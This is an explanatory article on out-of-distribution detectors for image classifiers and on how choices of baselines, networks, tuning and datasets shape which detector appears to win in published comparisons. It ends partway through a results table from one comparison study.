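# Do out-of-distribution detection methods that win in their own papers still win in fair comparisons?

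## What out-of-distribution detectors do and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means spotting inputs that a machine-learning model should not classify because they belong to none of the categories it learned. An ordinary image classifier has no "none of these" option. It divides a total probability of 1 among the categories it learned and predicts the one with the largest share. A network trained to tell ten diseases apart will therefore assign one of those ten to a patient who has an eleventh, often with high confidence. An OOD detector is an extra rule that runs alongside the classifier and flags such inputs so that a person or a fallback system can take over.

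The name "out-of-distribution detection" comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Researchers have since proposed dozens of detectors, mostly for images. The paper that introduces a detector usually reports that it beats earlier ones, but groups that later compare many detectors side by side find that none wins everywhere. The value of a published win depends on what the detector computes and how researchers tested it.

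### A house number and a ten-class network

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains pictures of the digits on house fronts. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) fed one picture from each set to a network trained on CIFAR-10. The network's top probability was 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 for the house number, so it gave almost no indication that the house number belonged to none of the ten classes.

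The CIFAR-10 picture is in-distribution (ID) for this network, and the house number is OOD. Under the standard definition, the distinction depends on an image's class. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that runs some 40 methods under one protocol, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as ID for any classifier trained to recognize dogs, because blur changes how the image looks (a covariate shift) but not its class. A picture of an apple is OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier because CIFAR-10 has no apple class (a semantic shift).

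A detector gives each input $x$ a score $S(x)$ and compares the score with a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ as ID if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \quad \text{otherwise flag it as OOD.}$$

Some papers reverse the sign, so that a high score means OOD, but this makes no substantive difference. $\lambda$ is usually set so that 95% of a set of ID images pass. This requires no OOD images, which is useful because someone deploying a classifier rarely knows what unusual inputs it will receive.

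Most of the detectors that appear often in papers are post-hoc, meaning that they compute a score from an already trained classifier without changing its weights. Training-based methods change how the network learns, and some also train it on images from outside its classes. One name can cover both kinds. Liu and colleagues' energy method works post-hoc, but they also tested a version that fine-tunes the network on a large pool of outside images. Fine-tuning reduced the share of OOD images that the detector missed from 33.0% to 3.3%, averaged over six OOD datasets. Readers who see "energy" in a results table therefore need to know which version was tested.

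### AUROC, FPR@95 and a disagreement between them

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that if one kind of input is much more common than the other, a detector that always guesses the common kind will be right most of the time. Papers mostly report two other numbers.

The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn ID input has a higher score than a randomly drawn OOD input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

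The second is FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. It is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass, so lower is better.

Two invented detectors, each with four ID and four OOD inputs, are enough to make these metrics disagree.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| ID scores | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
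| OOD scores | 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.95, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 |
| AUROC | 14/16 (87.5%) | 12/16 (75%) |
| OOD accepted when all ID must pass | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| ID flagged when all OOD must be caught | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

There are 16 ways to pair an ID input with an OOD input. For detector A, the three high ID scores are above all four OOD scores, and the ID score of 0.4 is above only 0.3 and 0.2, so the ID input scores higher in 14 pairs. For detector B, every ID score is above three of the OOD scores and below the fourth, 0.95, so the ID input scores higher in 12 pairs. A's AUROC is therefore 14/16, or 0.875, well above B's 12/16, or 0.75.

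Now suppose that every ID input must be accepted (with only four, 95% has to mean all of them). A's threshold has to drop to 0.4 to accept its lowest-scoring ID input, so A also accepts two of the four OOD inputs, those at 0.6 and 0.5. B's threshold can stay at 0.6, so B accepts only one, at 0.95. B therefore wins, although only the metric has changed. A's one badly scored ID input puts two of the 16 pairs in the wrong order under AUROC, but under the second metric it sets A's threshold for all inputs.

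The last row of the table matters because papers differ in which class they call positive. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ID as positive, as do most of the papers that introduced the best-known detectors. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, which they describe as the convention in machine learning. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, because negating all the scores and swapping the classes leaves every pairwise comparison intact. But it changes FPR@95, which with OOD as positive becomes the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, call this quantity FNR@95 and warn that an earlier paper printed it as FPR@95. In the toy example, the switch makes A the winner again, because catching all of B's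 OOD inputs means setting the threshold above 0.95, which rejects all of B's ID inputs.

Many papers also report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPR depends on which class is treated as positive and on the ratio of ID to OOD inputs in the test set, so an AUPR figure is hard to interpret without knowing both.

### Detectors that read the class outputs

An image classifier ends in two steps. Its penultimate layer turns the image into a list of numbers, the features $h$, of which there are 512 in the ResNet-18 networks common in CIFAR work. The final layer combines them into one number per class, the logits $z = W^\top h + b$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

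$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) sort detectors by whether they use the probabilities, the logits or the features, and this choice of input accounts for much of what a detector misses.

The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k.$$

MSP relies on the fact that a network tends to be less confident about kinds of inputs it has never seen. Its confidence on those inputs can still be high. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%. But a detector only needs ID inputs to score higher than OOD inputs, and they generally do. With CIFAR-10 as ID and photographs of scenes as OOD, the AUROC was 95%. MSP requires almost no extra computation, and it became the baseline that every later detector has to beat.

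ODIN, from Liang and colleagues, makes two changes to MSP. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, and it first nudges each pixel slightly in whatever direction raises the top probability:

$$S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k(\tilde x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(\tilde x)/T}}, \qquad \tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x;T)\big).$$

Here $p_k(x;T)$ is the softmax probability at temperature $T$. The nudge tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. One of the ODIN paper's CIFAR-10 experiments used $T = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0012$. At such a high temperature, every probability is close to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, and the score depends roughly on how far the top logit is above the average logit. This makes ODIN at high temperature similar to a logit-based detector.

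Maximum logit goes the whole way and drops the softmax:

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_k z_k.$$

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, argued for using the top logit on large datasets. ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has many classes that look alike. A network may split its probability among several of them and give an ordinary ID image a low MSP. The top logit is not divided in this way. On CIFAR-10, which has ten well-separated classes, switching from MSP to the top logit raised the average AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22%. With Places365, a dataset covering 365 kinds of scene, as ID, the switch raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%.

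The energy score of Liu and colleagues uses all the logits at once:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Taking the logarithm of MSP shows how the two are related:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k z_k - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

An ID image tends to raise both terms on the right, so the subtraction cancels much of the difference that a detector could have used. For example, a three-class network might give one image logits of 10, 2 and 1, and another image logits of 5, −3 and −4. The second set is the first minus 5, so the softmax is identical and MSP is 0.9995 for both, but the energy scores are about 10 and 5. The CIFAR-10 picture and the SVHN house number showed a similar pattern, with probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The energy score is close to the maximum logit, since the log-sum can exceed the largest logit by at most $\log K$,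 which is 2.3 for ten classes.

Energy's own paper also reports a real case of the disagreement between detectors A and B. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, energy has a better FPR@95 than MSP (35.59% against 48.49%) but a worse AUROC (90.96% against 91.89%).

These scores are old for the field but are still used as building blocks. *TriScore* (2026) starts from energy but first subtracts from each logit a typical value for that class on ID data, because some classes get large logits regardless of the image. Researchers also still disagree about which simple score is better. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) ranks a temperature-scaled version of MSP above maximum logit in general, because the softmax denominator includes all the logits. Hendrycks and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet-1K and Places365. Both arguments are plausible,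 which is a reason not to rely much on a plausible mechanism when choosing a detector.

### Detectors that read internal features

The step from features to logits loses information. A CIFAR-10 network with 512 features and ten logits has hundreds of directions in feature space along which an image's features can change without changing any logit. An image can therefore be far from all the training images along those directions and still have normal logits.

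The Mahalanobis detector of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measures distance in feature space directly. It computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class over the training data and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, with directions of large natural spread counting for less:

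$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

Lee and colleagues claimed the state of the art with a fuller version, which makes a small ODIN-style change to the pixels, computes a score at several layers of the network and takes a weighted sum. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, the formula alone reached an AUROC of 93.92%, below the 96.65% they measured for ODIN. With both additions it reached 99.14%. Later comparisons do not always run the full version. Tajwar and colleagues kept only the penultimate layer, because the layer weights come from tuning on OOD examples, and OpenOOD lists the single-layer and multi-layer forms as separate detectors. A re-run that finds Mahalanobis weak may have tested a reduced version, so the version used is the first thing to check.

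The formula treats each class as a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a normality test on real features and found that the clouds are not Gaussian. Their k-nearest-neighbours detector (KNN) makes no assumption about shape. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and scores an input by its distance to the $k$-th closest training vector:

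$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\big\| \hat h(x) - \hat h_{(k)} \big\|_2, \qquad \hat h = h/\|h\|_2.$$

The KNN paper used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100. The method does not work well without the scaling step. KNN beat Mahalanobis on the paper's CIFAR-10 average over five OOD datasets (an FPR@95 of 29.15% against 37.94%), but Mahalanobis did much better on SVHN (9.24% against 27.97%). KNN must keep the training set's features in memory. The paper reports search times of milliseconds, but in OpenOOD's timings KNN is among the methods that can take orders of magnitude longer than the fastest ones.

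Wang and colleagues describe a weakness of scores that measure only how far a feature vector is from the bulk of the training data. These scores ignore which class an input resembles, and they do worse on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs where fine distinctions between classes matter.

### Detectors that combine the two

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, is Wang and colleagues' attempt to use both sources. It first finds the subspace in which most of the variation in the training features lies. For a new image, it measures the length $r(x)$ of the part of the feature vector that falls outside that subspace. A constant $\alpha$ rescales this residual so that, on training data, it is on average as large as the top logit. The rescaled residual then joins the real logits as the logit of one invented extra class, and the softmax probability of that class is the OOD score.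 After a change of scale that preserves the ranking, and with the sign turned so that high means ID, the whole construction reduces to

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k} - \alpha\, r(x),$$

which is the energy score with a penalty for unusual features. On one ImageNet-1K network, ViM's average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 90.91%, against 86.62% for the best baseline.

ReAct and ASH also use both stages, but they edit the features and then let the final layer do its usual work. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, noticed that OOD images often drive a few units of the penultimate layer to very high values, and that these values inflate the logits. ReAct caps every feature at a constant $c$ and computes the score, normally energy, from the result:

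$$\bar h = \min(h, c), \qquad S_{\text{ReAct}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{\bar z_k}, \quad \bar z = W^\top \bar h + b.$$

The cap $c$ is set so that 90% of ID activations fall below it. With ImageNet-1K as ID and iNaturalist as OOD, the cap alone reduced FPR@95 from 55.72% to 20.38%. Capping lowers classification accuracy by about one point, but a user can avoid this loss by classifying accepted images from the original features.

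ASH (activation shaping), which Djurisic and colleagues introduced in 2023, is more drastic. Zhang and colleagues describe it as removing a large portion of the activations in a late layer and simplifying the rest. If this operation, $s$, is applied at the penultimate layer, the logits become $z' = W^\top s(h) + b$, and an output score such as energy is computed from them. Oddly, removing most of a network's late activations can make it better at detecting unusual inputs, but the success of both ReAct and ASH depends heavily on the network having the right kind of activations.

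### Datasets and settings

Most of the literature uses four image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. SVHN is usually the OOD dataset, though Lee and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also train networks on it and treat it as ID. ImageNet-1K, with 1.2 million training images at much higher resolution, is the standard large-scale test. The same dataset can be ID or OOD depending on the experiment. For example, CIFAR-100 is ID for a network trained on it but OOD for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

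OOD datasets differ in how hard they are to detect. Near-OOD images resemble the ID data, and far-OOD images plainly differ from it. For CIFAR-10, OpenOOD's near group is CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of objects), and its far group is house numbers, handwritten digits, textures and scenes. The picture that got a probability of 0.99 belongs to the far group, which is meant to be easier. ImageNet-1K has a thousand classes, which makes it hard to separate near from far by subject matter, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. On ImageNet-1K, MSP's AUROC is 76% for the near group and 85% for the far group.

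A setting is one combination of ID dataset, OOD dataset, network, training recipe and metric. Changing any of these can change the scores a lot. Three of the papers above test plain MSP, which has nothing to tune, on the pair of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Its FPR@95 is 48.5% on Liu and colleagues' WideResNet, 59.7% on the KNN paper's ResNet-18 and 67.5% on Lee and colleagues' 34-layer ResNet. Energy's FPR@95 on this pair is 35.6% in Liu and colleagues' paper and 54.4% in the KNN paper. Comparing the KNN paper's energy figure with Liu and colleagues' MSP figure would make MSP look better, although energy has the lower FPR@95 in both papers.

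The number of settings also grows quickly. Liu and colleagues' main post-hoc comparison uses one ID dataset and one network, but its six OOD datasets and three metrics make 18 settings. Energy beats MSP in 14 of them. MSP wins the other four, which are the texture and house-number datasets under AUROC and AUPR. Averaged across the OOD datasets, energy leads in FPR@95 and AUROC, and MSP leads in AUPR by 0.09 points.

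## How a paper comes to show its own method winning

A typical results table in a detector paper has one row per detector and one column per OOD dataset, with an average on the right. The new method is in the bottom row, with its best results in bold. The authors choose almost everything in the table, including which earlier detectors to include, whether to run them or copy their published scores, which network to use, how much to tune each method, and how many versions of their own method to enter. They also choose which number to report in the abstract. These choices can favor the new method even when every number in the table is correct.

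### A survey of more than 100 papers

Only the choice of datasets has been surveyed on a large scale. For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues charted which ID and OOD datasets were used in more than 100 recent papers from the main machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. The papers covered OOD detection and open-set recognition, a neighbouring field with essentially the same goal. The combinations of datasets differed from paper to paper, even after the first version of OpenOOD offered a common test in 2022. The open-set papers agreed with each other more, but the tests they shared were small-scale.

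The chart covers only datasets, not who ran the baselines or how they were tuned, so it doesn't show how common the problems below are. It does show that two papers reporting an "average on CIFAR-10" have often averaged over different datasets. The choice of datasets can decide which detector wins, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency partly explains why no detector wins everywhere.

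### Four recent method papers

The other choices are visible only in individual papers. Four papers from November 2025 to June 2026 illustrate them here. Two came from a search for the phrase "state-of-the-art", which favours papers that claim to win, and the other two were hand-picked, so the four can't be used to estimate how often new methods win.

- Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025), in *RankOOD*, train a network to rank the classes in a fixed order for each predicted class, and flag inputs that break the order.
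- Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, score an input by how much it would add to the diversity of the training features. They call the method VNS.
- Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, multiply an existing score by a factor that they compute from the network's last feature maps, before the network averages each map into a single number.
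- Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, score an input by how sharply the energy function curves around its features. They call the method FOLD.

| Paper | Where the new method comes first | Where it does not | Baseline scores | Data for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denipitiyage and colleagues | Near-OOD, with ImageNet-200 as ID | Second on the near-OOD average, third on the far-OOD average | Apparently copied from OpenOOD | OpenOOD's validation images |
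| Pasarkar and Dieng | CIFAR-10; ImageNet-1K averaged over three networks | FPR@95 on CIFAR-100; ImageNet-1K on a ResNet-50 | Re-run | ID images and random noise |
| Hassan and colleagues | CIFAR and ImageNet averages, when combined with ReAct | ImageNet on a ResNet-50, when used without ReAct | Re-run | No OOD validation set |
| Park and colleagues | Average over four ID datasets | AUROC on ImageNet-1K; FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 | Copied from OpenOOD | OpenOOD's validation images |

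Each of the four methods comes first in some comparisons but not all. The papers mostly report this in the body, but an abstract has less room. RankOOD's average near-OOD result is second to that of Outlier Exposure, a method that trains on outside images. The RankOOD abstract leads with the one ID dataset on which RankOOD comes first.

Headline percentages can also be hard to compare, because some are relative reductions and others are percentage points. Hassan and colleagues report that Catalyst cuts the average false positive rate on CIFAR-10 by 32.87%. This is a relative reduction, from 19.65% for the best baseline to 13.19%, or 6.46 points. Park and colleagues report a reduction of 2.30%, which is in points, from 42.42% to 40.12%. Measured in points, the first gain is less than three times as large as the second, though someone who read only the two abstracts would think it was 14 times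 as large.

A new method also has an advantage when it is entered in several versions. Catalyst can use the mean, the standard deviation or the maximum of each feature map, with or without ReAct, so its main tables have six rows for the new method and one for most baselines. The best version changes with the network. On MobileNet-v2, one of the four ImageNet networks, the maximum version with ReAct has the lowest FPR@95, at 29.33%. The standard-deviation version with ReAct gets 31.56%, which is worse than the 31.06% of an older combination, ReAct with DICE (a method that drops some of the final layer's weights). A user has to pick a version before seeing the results, so can't count on getting the best of the six.

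Hassan and colleagues' winning entries also combine methods. On three of the four ImageNet networks, Catalyst without ReAct has a higher, and so worse, FPR@95 than SCALE, a 2023 method that rescales activations. The main tables don't include SCALE with ReAct, which would be a closer match for Catalyst with ReAct.

On CIFAR, the RankOOD, VNS and FOLD papers all average over three trained networks. Averaging matters more for some detectors than for others. In Denipitiyage and colleagues' near-OOD results for CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of FPR@95 across three runs is 0.38 points for KNN but 7.33 points for ReAct. A paper that tested ReAct on a single network could make it look much better or worse than it is. On ImageNet-1K, where training takes a lot of compute, Pasarkar and Dieng use one published network per architecture, as do Park and colleagues, so their tables don't show this variation.

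### A better network on one side

OpenOOD includes results for the same detectors on differently trained networks, so it is possible to take an unequal comparison apart. AugMix is a training recipe that blends each training image with distorted versions of itself. Its purpose is to make classifiers more robust, but it often improves OOD detection as well. Zhang and colleagues report these near-OOD AUROCs on ImageNet-1K:

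| | MSP | ASH | ASH's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.02 | 78.17 | 2.15 |
| AugMix network | 77.49 | 82.16 | 4.67 |
| Gain from AugMix | 1.47 | 3.99 | |

Suppose that a paper proposing ASH ran it on the AugMix network and took the MSP score from the plain one. The paper would report a gain of 82.16 − 76.02 = 6.14 points. With both detectors on the same network, the gain is 2.15 or 4.67 points. The rest comes from the network:

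$$6.14 = \underbrace{1.47}_{\text{AugMix, under MSP}} + \underbrace{4.67}_{\text{ASH, on AugMix}} = \underbrace{3.99}_{\text{AugMix, under ASH}} + \underbrace{2.15}_{\text{ASH, on plain}}$$

The two ways of splitting the 6.14-point total give different results because AugMix helps ASH more than it helps MSP. ASH's share therefore depends on the split, but it is not close to the whole total in either.

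Testing two methods on different networks can also reverse their ranking. ReAct beats MSP by 1.36 points when both use the plain network and by 2.45 points when both use the AugMix network. But MSP on the AugMix network gets 77.49%, slightly better than ReAct's 77.38% on the plain network.

### Copied numbers

Copying baseline scores from an earlier paper can introduce this kind of mismatch without anyone intending it.

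Copying baseline scores saves computing time, and it doesn't make a comparison less fair when the set-up is the same. Park and colleagues mark their baseline scores as copied from OpenOOD, and they follow OpenOOD's datasets, architectures and validation split. Pasarkar and Dieng re-ran one of these baselines, KNN, on OpenOOD's own CIFAR-10 networks and got an average FPR@95 of 27.52%, exactly the figure that Park and colleagues copied.

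RankOOD is a less clear case. For the baselines it shares with OpenOOD, the AUROCs and standard deviations match OpenOOD's to the second decimal place, so Denipitiyage and colleagues very probably copied them. OpenOOD trained its CIFAR and ImageNet-200 networks for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), while Denipitiyage and colleagues trained RankOOD's for 500 on CIFAR and 300 on ImageNet-200. RankOOD is a training method, so its network has to differ from the baselines' in some way, but they could have trained it for the same number of epochs.

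In one of the paper's own experiments, most of the improvement comes from the network rather than the new score. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, MSP has an FPR@95 of 24.24% on a normally trained network. On the RankOOD network, MSP's rate is 37.12% lower in relative terms, or about 15.2%. Replacing MSP with RankOOD's own score lowers the rate to 12.23%. So about nine of the twelve points come from the network and three from the new score. The experiment can't show whether the nine points come entirely from the ranking objective, which is a legitimate part of the method, or partly from longer training.

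The mismatch is much larger in an older paper. *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2022) combines the detection results of several networks, seven for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet-1K, and compares them with single-network results copied from the KNN paper. On ImageNet-1K, its average FPR@95 is 28.10%, against 38.47% for the best copied baseline. The five networks include large Swin transformers and a ResNeXt-101 pre-trained on about a billion images, although the caption of the results table describes all the methods as based on ImageNet-1K data only.

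Xue and colleagues also report KNN on each of the five networks separately, so the gain from using a better network can be distinguished from the gain from combining networks. On iNaturalist, the copied baseline has an FPR@95 of 30.18%, the best single Swin network has 5.65% and the ensemble has 5.01%, so almost all of the improvement comes from using a better network. Averaged over the four OOD datasets, however, the best single network has 36.47%, and combining the networks accounts for 8.37 points of the 10.37-point improvement. The ensemble does help, but the headline comparison doesn't separate the two effects, and on iNaturalist it is seriously misleading.

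A copied number can also differ from the result of a new run. Xue and colleagues list KNN's average FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 as 30.77%, which they attribute to the KNN paper, but they got 29.17% when they ran KNN themselves on a ResNet-18. The 1.6-point difference is small compared with the gains they claim, but larger than the 0.62 points by which VNS beats KNN on CIFAR-10 in Pasarkar and Dieng's table.

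### A tuned method against an untuned baseline

Most detectors have settings to choose, such as KNN's number of neighbours or ReAct's cap. If researchers tune a new method on the network at hand but run each baseline at the values recommended in its original paper, part of the new method's lead comes from the tuning. For example, Xue and colleagues tried nine values of $k$ on four of their ImageNet networks and used whichever gave the lowest false positive rate, while the copied baselines kept their original settings.

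MSP has nothing to tune, which hides a subtler version of the problem. FOLD divides the feature vector $h$ by a power of its own length before computing the score:

$$\tilde h = \frac{h}{\|h\|^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the features stay as they are, and with $\alpha = 1$ every feature vector has length 1. Park and colleagues choose $\alpha$ on OpenOOD's validation images, and on CIFAR-10 the best value is 1. Nothing about this step is specific to FOLD, and in a separate experiment they apply it to the baselines too. The CIFAR-10 averages are as follows:

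| | AUROC, $\alpha = 0$ | AUROC, $\alpha = 1$ | FPR@95, $\alpha = 0$ | FPR@95, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.83 | 92.01 | 37.21 | 27.84 |
| FOLD | 89.72 | 92.46 | 51.40 | 29.43 |

The main table compares FOLD with rescaling ($\alpha = 1$) to MSP without it ($\alpha = 0$), and FOLD leads by 2.63 points of AUROC. When MSP gets the same rescaling, the lead shrinks to 0.45 points, and MSP has the better FPR@95. Without rescaling for either method, MSP is ahead on both metrics. So on CIFAR-10, rescaling accounts for most of FOLD's advantage over the simplest baseline, and the curvature score adds little. On ImageNet-200, partial rescaling raises MSP's AUROC from 87.41% to 88.31%, against 88.65% for FOLD. The paper presents these results as evidence that rescaling is useful for other detectors, which is true, but they are also a good reason to apply it to the baselines in the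 main table.

The data used for tuning also matters. Park and colleagues have a variant of FOLD, AutoFOLD, that sets $\alpha$ without any OOD images. Instead, it removes the correct class's logit for ID images, so that they look like images of an unknown class. FOLD's best version averages 87.91% AUROC over the four ID datasets, against 86.28% for ReAct, the best baseline. AutoFOLD's best version averages 86.24%, slightly below ReAct. This comparison is hard on AutoFOLD because the tunable baselines had OOD validation images. But it suggests that access to those images improves FOLD's score by about as much as its whole lead over ReAct.

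Pasarkar and Dieng tune every tunable method the same way, including their own, using a mixture of ID images and random noise. This avoids assuming anything about the OOD data. It still isn't quite neutral, because tuning on noise may work better for some detectors than for others, and they acknowledge that the noise may not resemble what a deployed system will encounter. But no alternative is obviously better. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) compares existing ways of tuning without given OOD images and finds none that is consistently best across datasets and networks. Tuning on the test images themselves is a separate and more serious fault.

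### Strong baselines that are missing

A method can also come first because its strongest competitors aren't in the table. Park and colleagues compare FOLD with 13 baselines, none newer than 2023. The VNS paper uses the same OpenOOD test sets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K, so its results give a rough idea of what FOLD's table would look like with more baselines.

On that network, FOLD's best version has an average AUROC of 88.28%, a little behind ASH at 88.71%. VNS gets 89.26%, and Pasarkar and Dieng report that SCALE and its successor AdaSCALE do better still. Park and colleagues could have included SCALE, which dates from 2023. FOLD would probably still have come first in the average over four ID datasets, because SCALE does badly on CIFAR-10, where Pasarkar and Dieng measure an AUROC of 85.11%.

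Adding VNS probably would have. FOLD's winning average is 87.91%. VNS scores 93.13% on CIFAR-10, 82.29% on CIFAR-100 and 89.26% on ImageNet-1K, so it would need only

$$4 \times 87.91 - (93.13 + 82.29 + 89.26) = 86.96\%$$

on ImageNet-200 to draw level, and plain MSP gets 87.41% there. This puts together numbers from two papers, which is exactly the practice that caused trouble above, although the matching KNN scores suggest that the set-ups are close. VNS also appeared only four months before FOLD, so leaving it out is understandable. Still, "outperforms prior methods" in an abstract can only mean the methods in the table.

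A strong baseline can look weak in a paper's comparison. Two of the papers test ASH on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. In Hassan and colleagues' table, ASH has an average FPR@95 of 20.96%, far better than MSP's 58.33%. In Pasarkar and Dieng's table, ASH has 81.62%, the worst of all twelve methods, while MSP has about 37%.

Different OOD datasets can't explain the whole gap. Both papers use SVHN, Textures and Places365, and ASH averages 82% on these three in Pasarkar and Dieng's results. The other paper's average of 20.96% over six datasets means that its rates sum to about 126, so its average on the shared three can't be above 42%. Something else must differ, most likely how the networks were trained or how ASH was set up. Whatever the cause, beating ASH on CIFAR-10 is a real achievement in the other paper but means almost nothing in Pasarkar and Dieng's, where ASH does so poorly.

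### Innocent explanations

A method can win in its own paper without any bad faith, because people usually design a detector with a particular difficulty in mind and then test it where that difficulty occurs. *TriScore* is designed for adversarial shift, in which an input can change the classifier's decision without disturbing the cue a detector relies on. It has the best average AUROC there in a comparison with 15 other post-hoc detectors, but according to its abstract it is only "competitive" on standard benchmarks. That is a useful result, though it would be misleading to quote the win without the standard-benchmark performance.

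The same thing happens less openly when a whole field uses the same kinds of models and test data. Zhang and colleagues note that most post-hoc methods suit convolutional networks such as ResNets, and that earlier work concentrated on far-OOD data. Such habits can also shape a method's assumptions. Pasarkar and Dieng point out that the argument for SCALE assumes ID images produce higher average activations than OOD images, which doesn't necessarily hold in transformers. An author who designs and tests a method on ResNets may never notice this limitation.

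Limited computing power is another ordinary reason for gaps in comparisons. Even OpenOOD left out three of the training methods on ImageNet for this reason, and a small group can't be expected to retrain 30 competing methods. Researchers who re-run someone else's method may also not know how to get the best out of it, and copying its published score avoids the suspicion that they ran it badly. Hassan and colleagues had little choice but to re-run the baselines, because the main baseline papers hadn't used several of the networks in Hassan's study. They followed each baseline's official code and tuning procedure.

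Reviewers may also expect a new method to win. This is plausible but hard to measure, because methods that lose mostly don't become papers. If it is true, it would bias published results even if every author were scrupulous. Of ten equally good ideas, the one that happened to do well on the datasets and networks its authors chose would get written up, and its lead would tend to shrink when someone else tested it.

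## How the choice of dataset pairs decides the winner

The winner of a comparison can depend on which datasets it includes, even when the comparison uses one network, tunes every method equally and re-runs all the baselines. To see how much this matters, Tajwar and colleagues removed most of the other differences and ran four detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. They gave none of the detectors OOD data for tuning, and no detector beat another on all 16 pairs.

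### Four detectors on 16 pairs

Tajwar and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID datasets. They paired each with the other two and with four more OOD datasets: CelebA (celebrity faces), STL-10 (objects in almost the same classes as CIFAR-10), TinyImageNet and LSUN (scenes). They left out CIFAR-10 with STL-10 and CIFAR-100 with CelebA because their classes overlap, which left 16 pairs. All four detectors used the same ResNet-34 networks, and every score is an average over three runs.

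The detectors included MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis. ODIN ran at a temperature of 1,000 and without its pixel nudge, because there is no principled way to choose the nudge's size without OOD data. Mahalanobis also ran without its nudge and in its single-layer form, so the main results are for reduced versions of both methods.

The fourth detector was the paper's own, Pairwise OOD Detection (POD). It keeps 20 training images from each class, averages the squared distance from a new image's features to those of each class's 20 images, and uses the smallest average:

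$$S_{\text{POD}}(x) = -\min_c \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} \big\| h(x) - h(z_{cj}) \big\|_2^2,$$

where $z_{cj}$ is the $j$-th stored image of class $c$. Unlike Mahalanobis, POD needs no covariance matrix.

The table gives wins and losses by AUROC over the 16 pairs, with FNR@95 as the tie-breaker. In the "tuned" columns, ODIN and Mahalanobis could use OOD data to choose their settings.

| | All training data | 10% of training data | All data, tuned | 10% of data, tuned |
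|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis v. ODIN | 12–4 | 3–13 | 11–5 | 6–10 |
| Mahalanobis v. MSP | 14–2 | 7–9 | 14–2 | 10–6 |
| Mahalanobis v. POD | 12–4 | 6–10 | 13–3 | 10–6 |
| ODIN v. MSP | 14–2 | 13–3 | 14–2 | 16–0 |
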